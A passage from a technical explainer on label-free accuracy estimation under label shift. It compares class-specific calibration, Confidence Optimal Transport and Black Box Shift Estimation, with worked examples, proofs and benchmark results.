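The class proportions do change once in the CIFAR experiments, between the imbalanced training set and the balanced validation set. A network calibrated for the training proportions will be underconfident when it predicts a class that is more common in the validation data, because those predictions are right more often there. Some of the bias that class-specific calibration corrects may therefore come from this label shift. That error can be measured using the validation labels, but no target labels are available for measuring the effect of a second shift between validation and target.

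Separate parameters can also increase the error. The MOVAL developers retrained the CIFAR-10 network with a schedule that gives rare classes more weight late in training. For this network, class-specific parameters raised the error of temperature scaling from 8.1 to 9.7 and that of thresholding from 5.9 to 6.7. They suggest sharing parameters among groups of similar classes, which reduced the errors to 8.0 and 5.7. Grouping also helps when validation data are scarce, because a class-specific parameter is fitted only to the items assigned to that class.

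An independent test on chest X-rays was more favourable. Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public datasets and tested them on the other two. Using separate thresholds for positive and negative predictions, rather than a single threshold, reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 6.4 points to 2.8. Separate offsets reduced the error from 6.8 points to 3.6. Class-specific temperatures made the classifiers much better calibrated but did not systematically improve the accuracy estimates.

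### A target with only the two rarest classes

The MOVAL developers say class-specific calibration is robust to label shift because it tracks performance separately for each class. To support this, they restricted the corrupted CIFAR-10 test images to the two classes that were rarest in training. Class-specific parameters reduced the error in estimated accuracy from 27.0 to 21.7 points, averaged over four calibration methods and four confidence scores. With all ten classes included, the same average fell from about 7.2 to 6.0 points. Class-specific calibration therefore helped in both cases, but its error was more than three times as large when the class proportions changed.

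The table shows the results for ordinary softmax confidence:

| Method | Ten classes, one parameter | Ten classes, one per class | Two rarest, one parameter | Two rarest, one per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 6.5 | 7.1 | 28.8 | 27.4 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 10.9 | 36.1 | 34.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 15.7 |
| Temperature, then threshold | 5.0 | 2.8 | 21.5 | 14.3 |

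Without calibration, average confidence was off by 57 points on the two rarest classes. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced the error to 14 or 16 points, which is still too large for most decisions about whether to use a classifier.

The remaining error arises because the target contains only two classes, so the network is wrong whenever it predicts one of the other eight. Those eight labels were often right in the validation data used to fit the class-specific parameters, so the parameters overestimate the labels' accuracy on the target.

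An uncalibrated score called energy had the smallest error in this test, 8.6 points, although its error was 29.4 points on the full test set of ten classes. Most likely, its estimate was far too low for the full test set and happened to be close once accuracy had fallen.

### Why the correction fails under label shift

In the two-score example, the confidence of each label already equals its precision on the source, so every temperature is 1, every offset is zero, and class-specific calibration changes nothing.

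When positives fall to 10% of the target data, the estimate is therefore still 0.83, while the true accuracy is 0.72. The precision of "positive" predictions has dropped from 0.75 to 0.25, and no temperature can lower their confidence to match, because confidence is the larger of two probabilities that sum to one and so is never below 0.5.

"Accuracy for class j" can mean either recall or precision. Label shift changes precision but not recall, so the claim of robustness depends on which one is meant. Li and colleagues use precision because the true class of a target item is unknown, so they can only use its predicted class to choose which parameter to apply.

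Flühmann and colleagues varied only the share of positives in chest X-ray test sets. With separate thresholds and offsets for each predicted class, the estimates were close to the true accuracy at the original share but became less accurate as the share changed, as did those made with a single offset. Flühmann and colleagues also used the estimated precisions to fill in a confusion matrix and calculate recall. The true recall stayed constant, as it must under label shift, but the estimates changed with the share of positives. In the two-score example with 10% positives, the old precisions give an estimated 27 true positives and 8 missed positives per 100 items, so the estimated recall is 0.77, although the true recall is still 0.90.

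The MOVAL developers acknowledge much of this. They designed the tool mainly for acquisition shifts, such as a new scanner or imaging protocol. They call it "not highly sensitive" to changes in class proportions but say it generally works best when the proportions match, because its parameters are closely tied to the confusion matrix. They consider its precision estimates reasonably reliable only if prevalence is similar in the two populations and the positive class is not extremely rare. If the estimated prevalence differs substantially from that of the validation data, they recommend manual review or more labels. That advice is sounder than the general claim of robustness, although a prevalence estimate based on the same confidences may itself be wrong under label shift.

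### Calibrating by true class

A correction based on the true class would survive label shift, because the gap between mean confidence and recall, m_j − r_j, stays fixed for each true class. The corrected estimate is

target accuracy = target average confidence − Σ_j q_j (m_j − r_j)

In the two-score example, the gaps are −0.1375 for positives and +0.1375 for negatives. With 10% positives, the correction is 0.1 × (−0.1375) + 0.9 × 0.1375 = 0.11. Subtracting it lowers the estimate from 0.83 to the true accuracy of 0.72. But the correction requires the target priors q_j, and anyone who has them can calculate accuracy directly from the recalls.

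The target priors can also be used to correct calibration by predicted class. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each labelled source item by the prior ratio of its true class before calibration. In the two-score example, the weights are 0.2 for positives and 1.8 for negatives. The 45 positives and 15 negatives with a high score then count as 9 and 27, so the calibrated probability of "positive" is 9 / 36 = 0.25, which is correct for the target. For low scores, the probability of "negative" becomes 63 / 64, or 0.98, and average confidence over all items is 0.72.

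Podkopaev and Ramdas estimate the prior ratios from unlabelled target data. They tested the weighting on prediction sets, which list several plausible labels and should contain the true one at a chosen rate. In an experiment on wine quality, they changed the proportions of three classes from 10%, 40% and 50% to 40%, 50% and 10%. Sets built without weights contained the true label less often than the chosen rate. Sets weighted by the true ratios came close to that rate, and sets weighted by estimated ratios did slightly worse.

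Prediction sets can also avoid the need for target priors. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider calibrating a separate threshold for each true class, using only source items of that class. To build a set for a new item, the method checks every possible label against that label's threshold, so it doesn't need to know the true label. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* (2023) notes that such class-conditional methods can improve robustness to label shift. If the sets contain the true label for 90% of the items in every class, they do so for 90% of the items in any mixture of the classes. A classifier's accuracy, however, usually depends on the mixture because its recall differs between classes, so estimating it requires some information about the target priors.

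## Matching predictions to the source label distribution by optimal transport

Average confidence and its class-specific versions treat each prediction separately, without checking whether the predicted class totals are plausible. If half the items in a batch are positive and a classifier labels 85% of the batch positive, at least 35% of its labels are wrong, however confident it is. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), which builds this check into the accuracy estimate.

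The check requires the true class totals in the target, which are unknown. COT uses the source totals instead, so it assumes that the class priors have not changed. It suits targets where the images are blurred or come from a new camera but the classes are as common as before. Under label shift, it can do worse than plain average confidence.

### Moving mass at the lowest cost

Optimal transport is the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost. Suppose bakery A has 60 loaves, bakery B has 40, and cafés X and Y want 50 each. Delivering a loaf costs 1 from A to X, 3 from A to Y, 4 from B to X and 1 from B to Y. If each bakery sent all its loaves to the café that is cheaper for it to supply, the total would be 100, but X would get 60 loaves and Y only 40. To meet both orders, A must send 10 of its loaves to Y, which raises the total to 120. This is the lowest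 possible total, because each loaf B sends to X forces A to send another to Y, which adds 5.

In general, there are masses a_i at the starting points, masses b_j at the destinations, and a cost c_ij for moving one unit from i to j. A transport plan lists the amount π_ij that moves along each route. The best plan solves

minimize Σ_i Σ_j π_ij c_ij

subject to π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j π_ij = a_i for every i, and Σ_i π_ij = b_j for every j

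The constraints require that the full amount at each starting point is moved and that each destination receives exactly the amount assigned to it. The total cost and the constraints are linear in the amounts π_ij, so this is a linear programme, and standard software finds an exact minimum. When the cost is a distance, the minimum is called the Wasserstein distance or earth mover's distance between the two distributions.

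### From predictions to labels

In COT, the starting points are the n target items, each with mass 1/n, and the destinations are the classes. The cost of moving an item to class j compares the classifier's probabilities f_1(x), f_2(x), … with the vector that has a 1 for class j and 0 everywhere else. An earlier workshop paper, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), adds up the absolute differences between the two vectors and halves the sum:

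c_j(x) = ½ [1 − f_j(x) + Σ_{k≠j} f_k(x)] = 1 − f_j(x)

The two parts are equal because the probabilities sum to one. An item with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 therefore has a transport cost of 0.33 to the first class, 0.76 to the second and 0.91 to the third.

Average confidence is the special case of this calculation in which the classes can receive any amount of mass. The optimal plan then sends every item to its most probable class, a distance of one minus its confidence. The average distance is one minus average confidence, which is the error rate that average confidence implies. This error estimate is therefore the distance from the classifier's outputs to the nearest possible label distribution, which is the distribution of the classifier's own predictions (the pseudo-label distribution).

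COT fixes the class totals at the source priors instead:

estimated error = min Σ_i Σ_j π_ij [1 − f_j(x_i)]

subject to π_ij ≥ 0, Σ_j π_ij = 1/n and Σ_i π_ij = p_j

The estimated accuracy is one minus this minimum. The workshop paper first applies temperature scaling on source data, because a classifier that is overconfident everywhere makes every cost too low. After that, the method needs no source data except the class proportions.

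Suppose the target for the two-score classifier is still half positive, but damaged inputs cause 80% of negatives to get a high score, instead of 30%. Now 85% of items get a high score and the label "positive". The true accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, while average confidence is 0.77. COT must assign exactly half the items to the positive class, so it moves 35% of all items from "positive" to "negative". Each of these counts as 0.75 of an error instead of 0.25, which adds 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175 to the estimated error and lowers the estimated accuracy to 0.59. This estimate is still too high, but by 4 percentage points, compared with 22 for average confidence.

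### What the proofs guarantee

Lu and colleagues prove that COT's estimate of the error is at least as high as average confidence's. Assigning item x to class j has a transport cost of 1 − f_j(x), which is at least one minus the item's highest probability. No plan can therefore have a lower average cost than sending every item to its predicted class, which gives the average-confidence estimate. The two estimates are equal when the predicted classes already have the source proportions.

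This one-sidedness was the aim. Earlier methods often underestimated error on changed data, and Lu and colleagues identify pseudo-label shift as a key sign that this is happening. Pseudo-label shift is the transport distance between the predicted labels and the true labels of the target. Moving an item between two different labels costs 1 and leaving it in place costs nothing, so the distance is the share of labels that has to move. With s_j for the share of items predicted as class j,

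pseudo-label shift = ½ Σ_j |s_j − q_j|

The true error is always at least this large. Pairing each item's predicted label with its own true label is a valid transport plan. It costs 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one, so its total cost is the error rate, and the lowest-cost plan cannot exceed that. In the example of malignant and benign images, the classifier labelled 17% of the target images malignant when 10% were, so the pseudo-label shift was 0.07 and the error was 0.11. The error was larger because two missed malignancies offset two of the nine false alarms in the count of images labelled malignant.

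The result about COT itself needs equal priors. If the source and target have the same class shares, COT's estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, whether or not the classifier is calibrated. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which holds because these costs are distances: a route through a third distribution cannot be shorter than the direct one. Here the route goes from the predicted labels to the classifier's probabilities, and from there to the true labels. The first leg is the error estimate of average confidence and the second is that of COT, so

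pseudo-label shift ≤ average-confidence error + COT error ≤ 2 × COT error

The error estimate from average confidence has no such lower bound. Suppose ten classes are equally common and a network assigns every new image to the same class with probability 1. Its average confidence is 100%, but its accuracy is 10%. The pseudo-label shift is 0.9, so the theorem guarantees that COT reports an error of at least 45%. COT reports 90%, the true error, because nine tenths of the predictions must move to another class at the maximum transport cost.

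The guarantee cannot be strengthened beyond one half. Suppose a classifier assigns half the items probability 1 of being positive and the other half probability 0.5, and predicts "positive" for ties. If only the first half are positive, the classifier is wrong on 50% of items and the pseudo-label shift is 0.5. COT matches the second half to "negative" at a transport cost of 0.5 each, so it estimates an error of 25%. It therefore misses half of the errors even though its assumption about the priors is correct.

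When the priors do change, a second use of the triangle inequality gives a weaker guarantee:

COT error ≥ ½ [pseudo-label shift − ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|]

The subtracted term is the size of the change in priors. If five percentage points move from one class to another, the guaranteed minimum drops by two and a half points. If the priors change by at least as much as the predictions are off, the bound is zero or negative, so it guarantees nothing.

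All of these results limit how far COT can underestimate the error. None limits how far it can overestimate it.

### A threshold on the costs, and smaller batches

COT's thresholded variant, COTT, counts expensive items instead of averaging the costs. It is to COT roughly what average thresholded confidence is to average confidence. COTT first solves the transport problem on the validation data and records the cost of each item. It then chooses a threshold t so that

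share of validation items with cost above t = error rate on the validation data

Finally, it solves the transport problem for the target and takes the share of items with costs above t as the estimated error.

Suppose a classifier gets two of ten validation items wrong, and the ten transport costs are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90. A threshold of 0.5 leaves two costs above it, matching the two errors. If four in ten target items have costs above 0.5, the estimated error is 40%, whether those four costs are 0.55 or 0.95 each. COTT therefore depends less on the exact size of the probabilities, but it assumes that a given cost separates right from wrong predictions equally well on both datasets. Lu and colleagues present the variant as empirically motivated, and the proofs about average costs do not apply to it.

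Setting the threshold also requires costs with fairly closely spaced values. In the two-score example, the share of validation items above the threshold can only be 0%, 10%, 60% or 100%, so no threshold matches the source error of 20%.

Solving the transport problem is slow for large datasets because the time grows with the cube of the number of items. The workshop paper therefore splits the target data into batches and averages their estimates. Dividing 50,000 items into 25 batches of 2,000 cuts the computation by a factor of about 600, and available software solves each batch within seconds.

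Smaller batches tend to raise the estimated error. Joining the best plans for all the batches gives a valid plan for the whole dataset, so the best plan for the whole dataset gives an estimate no higher than the batch average. The estimates differ because class proportions vary by chance from batch to batch. A random batch of 100 items from 100 equally common classes misses about 37 of the classes, yet COT assigns one item to each class. A classifier that was always right and always certain would therefore get an estimated error of about 37%. Real classifiers are unsure about some items, and reassigning those adds less to the estimate, but chance variation still inflates it. In the workshop experiments, COT deteriorated with only one or two items per class and worked best with at least ten. Average thresholded confidence was barely sensitive to the number of items, though COT beat it from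 1,000 items upwards.

### Results on changed images

The workshop experiments used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). Lu, Wang and colleagues took three networks pretrained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, trained them further on each dataset, and applied temperature scaling using 10,000 validation images. They then estimated the networks' error on test images corrupted by fog, blur, changed brightness and other effects at five levels of severity.

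The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, averaged over the networks. The disagreement method trains a second network and estimates the error as the share of target items on which the two networks disagree.

| Corrupted dataset | Average confidence | Disagreement | Average thresholded confidence | COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.4 | 21.8 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
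| Tiny ImageNet | 13.0 | 33.6 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

COT's advantage was largest on severe corruptions, where the other methods often underestimated the error. Its estimation error also varied less between networks. On CIFAR-10, the estimation error of average thresholded confidence was 3.2 points for ResNet50 and 6.9 for VGG11, while COT's was 1.5 and 1.9. The workshop paper acknowledges that the test of the disagreement method may have been unfair. Both of that method's networks started from the same weights, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

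The full paper extended the benchmark to natural changes, such as images from other sources, and to new subpopulations, where a class contains kinds of object missing from training, like new breeds of dog. Across the benchmark, Lu and colleagues report errors up to three times lower than those of the best earlier methods.

The corruption results show how well COT works when its assumption is true by construction. Adding fog to a photograph of a horse does not change how many horses are in the test set, so the source and target class shares match exactly. COT uses this fact, unlike average confidence. The comparison between the two methods is fair when the class shares are known to be stable, but it gives no evidence about a target where they may have changed.

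Another research group has since confirmed that COTT does well on image benchmarks. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, compared estimators on ten families of image datasets, using several networks saved at different stages of training. COTT had a mean absolute error of 6.72 points, second only to their own method, FRAP, at 6.53. FRAP combines the classifier's probabilities with those of CLIP, a large model trained on images and their captions, and measures how far the classifier agrees with the combination. FRAP's error rose to 7.32 when they replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, so COTT did about as well without a second model.

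### The two-score example under label shift

In the two-score example, the transport cost of moving a high-scoring item is 0.25 to "positive" and 0.75 to "negative". For a low-scoring item, it is 0.875 to "positive" and 0.125 to "negative". Half the source items are positive, so COT sends half the target items to each class, whatever the true target proportions are.

| Positives in target | High scores in target | Average confidence | COT's estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
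|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 0.83 | 0.725 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

In the middle row, COT is off by five points even though there is no shift and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Calibration makes the probabilities right on average, but it doesn't guarantee that the predicted labels occur in the right proportions. Here the classifier labels 60% of items positive when only 50% are, because it mislabels more negatives than positives. COT must move the surplus 10% to "negative", which adds 0.5 per moved item to the transport cost. Average confidence already gives the correct error rate, so this addition counts some errors twice.

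With 90% positives, 84% of items get a high score, and COT sends 34% of the items from "positive" to "negative":

estimated error = 0.50 × 0.25 + 0.34 × 0.75 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.40

The true error is 0.12. Most of the additional "positive" labels are correct because there are more positives, but COT treats them as evidence of error. Average confidence, at 0.77, already underestimates accuracy, and COT can only lower the estimate further.

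With 10% positives, COT is almost exactly right:

estimated error = 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 0.875 + 0.50 × 0.125 = 0.275

COT's estimate of 27.5 errors among 100 target items is close to the true count of 28 only by coincidence. The classifier makes 27 of its errors on negatives with a high score and one on a positive with a low score. COT estimates 9 errors among the high-scoring items and 18.5 among the low-scoring ones. It matches 14 low-scoring items to the label "positive", although only one of the 64 low-scoring items is a positive. Its underestimate of 18 errors in the high-scoring group and its overestimate of 17.5 in the low-scoring group nearly cancel.

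As the share of positives rises from 0% to 100%, the true accuracy rises steadily from 0.70 to 0.90. COT's estimate rises from 0.69 to a peak of 0.81 when a third of the items are positive, because half of all items then get a high score and nothing has to move. It then falls to 0.56 when all the items are positive. The estimate equals the true accuracy only at about 7% and 41% positives, so the close match at 10% is a coincidence.

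COT also ranks the two classifiers in the wrong order in this example. The second classifier has recalls of 0.70 on positives and 0.90 on negatives. With 10% positives, its accuracy is 0.88, but COT estimates 0.60, as in the bottom row with the classes swapped. The first classifier has a higher estimate, 0.725, but a lower true accuracy, 0.72.

When class proportions change, COT overestimates the error of even a perfect classifier. If a classifier is always right and always certain, its outputs are the true target labels, and COT's estimated error is ½ Σ_j |p_j − q_j|, the size of the change in priors. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of the clinic's patients and the detector is flawless, COT reports an error of 4.9% when the true error is zero, because it counts every additional correctly flagged patient as a false alarm.

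### Later transport methods and the class totals

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the source totals. It estimates the performance of detectors that decide whether a radar echo contains a target or only clutter (reflections from the surroundings). Like COT, its estimator computes the transport distance between the detector's probabilities and the labels of its training data. A second version adds a threshold to limit the influence of unusual transport costs. The paper reports that both versions consistently beat other label-free methods on measured radar data.

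Zang and colleagues also argue that average confidence tends to overestimate performance under distribution shift, and that a reference independent of the detector's predictions avoids this. However, the reference must also match the label distribution in the new scene. If half the training echoes contained a target and only 1% of the deployed ones do, the method would estimate a 49% error for a perfect detector that is always certain. For radar, the share of echoes with a target may well depend on how busy the area is.

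The source totals could be replaced with estimates of the target's, but the classifier's predictions are a poor basis for those estimates. *OT Score* (2025) uses optimal transport to give confidence scores to individual predictions on a new dataset, and it weights the classes by their shares among the pseudo-labels. It acknowledges in its conclusion that unreliable pseudo-labels can bias these shares. In the two-score example with 10% positives, 36% of the pseudo-labels would be positive. If COT took its totals from these pseudo-labels, it could match every item to its predicted class, and its accuracy estimate would again be the average confidence.

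The choice of cost also matters when the correct totals are available. *OTTER* (2024) uses transport to improve predictions rather than to estimate accuracy. It works with zero-shot models, which classify items without having seen labelled examples of the task, and sets the cost of assigning item x to class j to −log f_j(x). The paper proves that if the totals are correct, transport preserves the best possible predictions under label shift.

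The logarithm makes this possible. Under label shift, the correct probability of class j in the target is the source probability times the prior ratio, divided by a number Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Its negative logarithm is

−log P(j|x) − log(q_j / p_j) + log Z(x)

The middle term depends only on the class j, and the last depends only on the item x. Because the class and item totals are fixed, these terms add the same amount to the cost of every plan and don't change which plan is best. The original and corrected probabilities therefore lead to the same assignment. COT's cost, 1 − f_j(x), lacks this property, and its average depends directly on probabilities calibrated for the source. Using the correct class totals would remove one of COT's errors under label shift, but not the error from using these probabilities.

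Estimating the totals is harder if the inputs within each class have also changed, which is the situation COT was meant for. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) studies the related task of using transport to carry labels from one dataset to another. Its experiments compare the results of the same transport procedure when given different estimates of the target's class shares and when given the true shares. On measurements of single biological cells, using the true shares raised recall by 0.324. Three standard estimators that assume label shift achieved only 4.7% to 17.8% of that gain, because a change in the measurement process had altered P(x|y). On Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in different styles, they achieved 29% to 43%.

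Estimators designed for transport did better in both cases. A nearest-neighbour estimator, which compares each target item with the most similar source items, achieved 69% of the gain on the cell data. JCPOT, which estimates the class shares by transport, achieved 59% on Office-Home. Neither was best on both datasets, so the right choice still depended on what had changed.

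## Inverting the confusion matrix to recover the new class priors

COT uses the source's class proportions in place of the target's, which fails when label shift has changed them. Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which Lipton and colleagues proposed for problems like the pneumonia clinic's, estimates the target's proportions instead. It uses labelled source data to measure how often the classifier gives each label to each true class, then solves for the class proportions that would produce the predictions seen on the target. The accuracy estimate is the average of the classes' recalls, weighted by these proportions.

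Researchers in quantification, the study of how to estimate class proportions in unlabelled data, call the same method adjusted classify and count. After submitting their paper, Lipton and colleagues learned that epidemiologists had used a version of the method in 1966.

### From predictions to priors

As before, s_i is the share of target items that the classifier labels i. Each of these items has some true class j, so

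s_i = Σ_j Q(ŷ = i | y = j) q_j

Label shift leaves the rates within each true class unchanged, so the source rates can replace the target rates:

s_i = Σ_j P(ŷ = i | y = j) q_j

This gives one equation for each class, with the priors q_j as the unknowns. We get the shares s_i by counting predictions on the target, and the rates from labelled source items held out from training. If M is the confusion matrix of these rates, with predicted classes as rows and true classes as columns, then s = Mq, and the new priors are q = M⁻¹s.

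With two classes, the solution is a single fraction:

q_1 = [s_1 − (1 − r_0)] / (r_1 + r_0 − 1)

The numerator is the share of items the classifier labels positive minus the false positive rate, which is the share it would label positive if no items were positive. The denominator is how much that share would rise if every item were positive.

In the two-score example with 10% positives, 36% of items get a high score. The formula gives (0.36 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.10, which is the true prior. The accuracy estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72, which is also correct, whereas average confidence gave 0.83. With 90% positives, 84% of items get a high score, and the method correctly gives a prior of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.88.

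It also ranks classifiers correctly. The second classifier, with recalls of 0.70 on positives and 0.90 on negatives, labels 16% of items positive when 10% are actually positive. The estimated prior is (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.10, and the estimated accuracy is 0.88.

Suppose the detector finds 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients, which fits the 0.1% of patients it flagged at first. In January it flags 5%, so the real pneumonia rate is (0.05 − 0.0004) / (0.6 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%. The detector's accuracy has fallen from 99.9% to 96.7%.

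### Prior ratios and soft predictions

Lipton and colleagues mainly work with joint frequencies, P(ŷ = i, y = j), instead of rates within each class. The equations then become

s_i = Σ_j P(ŷ = i, y = j) w_j, where w_j = q_j / p_j

and the solution is the list of prior ratios. In the two-score example, the equations are

0.45 w_1 + 0.15 w_0 = 0.36

0.05 w_1 + 0.35 w_0 = 0.64

The solution is w_1 = 0.2 and w_0 = 1.8, the same weights that corrected this classifier's calibration earlier.

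In *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that a classifier's average loss on the target equals its average loss on the source when each source item is weighted by its class's ratio. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this gives a target accuracy of 0.2 × 0.45 + 1.8 × 0.35 = 0.72. This equals the prior-weighted recall because w_j P(ŷ = j, y = j) = q_j r_j.

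BBSE also has a soft version, which uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. In the two-score example, the mean probability of "positive" is 0.6875 on source positives, 0.3125 on source negatives and 0.35 on the target. The target prior is therefore (0.35 − 0.3125) / (0.6875 − 0.3125) = 0.10.

Neither version needs a calibrated classifier. Suppose the classifier reported 0.99 for high scores and 0.40 for low ones, instead of the calibrated 0.75 and 0.125. The three means would be 0.931, 0.577 and 0.6124, and the formula would still give 0.10. The distortion affects the source and target means in the same way, so it cancels.

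The soft version can also work when the hard one fails. A detector for a rare disease may never give a patient more than a 50% chance of having it, so it labels everyone healthy and its labels carry no information about prevalence. But if its mean probability is 0.20 for sick patients, 0.05 for healthy ones and 0.08 on the target, the soft version estimates prevalence as (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 20%. Since the detector labels everyone healthy, its estimated accuracy is then 80%. For such cases, Lipton and colleagues also suggest merging the classes the classifier cannot separate or using a pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix.

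### What the method requires

Every class in the target must also occur in the source. If one does not, the matrix has no column for it, and the solution assigns its items to the other classes.

The matrix must also be invertible, meaning that no class's column of rates is a weighted sum of the others. With two classes, this fails only if r_1 + r_0 = 1, as when a classifier labels 30% of positives and 30% of negatives "positive". A classifier can be worse than chance and still satisfy the condition. For example, a classifier with r_1 = 0.2 and r_0 = 0.3 would label 65% of items positive if 10% of them are positive, and the formula gives (0.65 − 0.70) / (−0.50) = 0.10.

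The third requirement is that the rates P(ŷ = i | y = j) stay the same. Ziegler and Czyż (2023), in *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, point out that this is weaker than label shift. The images within a class may change, for example in their backgrounds, as long as the classifier still predicts each label for that class at the same rates. The weaker condition is also enough for the accuracy estimate, because the recalls are the diagonal entries of the same matrix.

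If the rates change, the estimate can move in the wrong direction. Suppose that in the two-score example the false positive rate rises from 30% to 40% while 10% of items are positive. The classifier now labels 45% of items positive, so the method estimates a prior of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.75, although the true accuracy has fallen to 0.63.

Ziegler and Czyż tested this in simulations with five classes, where recall was 85% in the source and varied in the target. The median error stayed modest when the two recalls differed by at most five percentage points, but grew considerably at larger differences.

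The solution rarely reveals such a change in the rates, because an invertible system has a solution for any list of prediction shares. The exception is when the solution is impossible. If only 20% of items in the two-score example got a high score, the estimated prior would be −0.17, because even a target with no positives should have 30% high scores. In a large sample, this would show that the rates had changed. For a broader check, Lipton and colleagues propose weighting the source items by the estimated ratios and testing whether their features then match the target's.

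### Guarantees and the original experiments

Lipton and colleagues prove that BBSE is consistent: if its assumptions hold, the estimated ratios and priors converge to the true ones as both samples grow. They also bound the error for n labelled source items, m unlabelled target items and k classes:

‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (C / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here ‖ŵ − w‖² is the sum of squared errors in the ratios, C is a constant, and σ is the smallest singular value of the joint confusion matrix. The matrix multiplies the length of any vector by at least σ, so inverting it can enlarge an error by a factor of up to 1/σ. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 3k/n¹⁰ − 2k/m¹⁰ if n > 80 log(n) / σ².

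With two equally common classes, σ is 0.5 for a perfect classifier, about 0.29 for the two-score classifier, and zero for a classifier that cannot tell the classes apart. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the candidate classifier with the largest σ, which requires only source labels. The term ‖w‖² grows when a class that was rare in the source becomes common, so they recommend collecting equal numbers of each class when the future proportions are unknown. The guarantee is conservative about sample size, and for the two-score classifier it applies only from about 8,500 labelled items.

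The same mathematics gives a test for label shift, because if the matrix is invertible, the distribution of predictions changes whenever the priors change. Lipton and colleagues tried this test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using three sets of 20,000 images and a small neural network. They removed some of the fives from the training and validation sets and compared the network's predictions on the validation and test sets. With half the fives missing, the test detected the shift more often than a standard test that compared the images directly.

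They next estimated prior ratios on MNIST, with equal class proportions in the source and random ones in the target. They trained the network on half the source images and used the other half to estimate the confusion matrix. The comparison method, kernel mean matching, weights the classes to make the source images resemble the target images. It requires inverting a matrix with a row for every image, which limited it to about 8,000 images. BBSE's error fell faster as the sample grew, and it could use the full dataset.

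On CIFAR-10, kernel mean matching was too slow to run. Lipton and colleagues varied the share of each class in turn from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and also drew 20 random target distributions at each of several strengths of shift. Retraining the network with the estimated ratios as weights improved its predictions. They measured the accuracy of the retrained classifiers and the error in the estimated ratios, but did not test estimates of the original classifier's accuracy. Their results therefore support only the first step of accuracy estimation, which is recovering the priors.

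### When two classes are hard to tell apart

A matrix can be invertible and still give useless priors. Ziegler and Czyż construct an example with three classes, here called A, B and C. The classifier recognizes A easily but can barely distinguish B from C:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

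The true target priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting the equation for "C" predictions from the one for "B" predictions gives

s_B − s_C = 0.02 (q_B − q_C)

To recover the difference between the two priors, the method has to multiply the difference between the prediction shares, along with its sampling noise, by 50.

Among 500 target items, the classifier should label about 105 as B and 103 as C. Suppose it labels 99 as B and 109 as C, which is well within normal chance variation. B's share minus C's is then −0.02, so the estimated difference in priors is −1. The two estimated priors still sum to the correct value of 0.4, so they are −0.3 for B and 0.7 for C. BBSE also returned negative priors when Ziegler and Czyż sampled 500 labelled and 500 unlabelled items from this example.

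The accuracy estimate is still correct despite this failure. The true accuracy is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.776, and the impossible priors also give 0.776. Classes B and C have the same recall, so shifting probability from one to the other doesn't change the estimate.

That depends on B and C having equal recalls. Suppose instead that the classifier labels 70% of true Bs and 68% of true Cs as B, while 2% of each class still go to A and the rest go to C. The recalls are now 0.70 for B and 0.30 for C, and the true accuracy is 0.816. If chance again moves six items from "B" to "C", the estimated priors are the same as before, but the estimated accuracy drops to 0.576. Poorly separated classes can therefore make the accuracy estimate unreliable when the classifier favours one of them.

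### Constraints and regularisation

The simplest way to handle negative values is to set them to zero, as Lipton and colleagues do with negative ratios before retraining. But with priors, the remaining values must then be rescaled to sum to one. In the example above, this would change the estimates from 0.6, −0.3 and 0.7 to 0.46, 0 and 0.54, which makes the one correct prior wrong. A better method is to search only among valid priors for those whose predicted shares are closest to the observed ones. This gives about 0.6, 0 and 0.4. It also raises the accuracy estimate in the last case from 0.576 to about 0.70, which halves the error but leaves it at 12 points.

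Azizzadenesheli and colleagues take a different approach, which they call Regularized Learning under Label Shifts (RLLS). They write each prior ratio as 1 + θ_j, so that θ = 0 means no shift, and solve

minimize ‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

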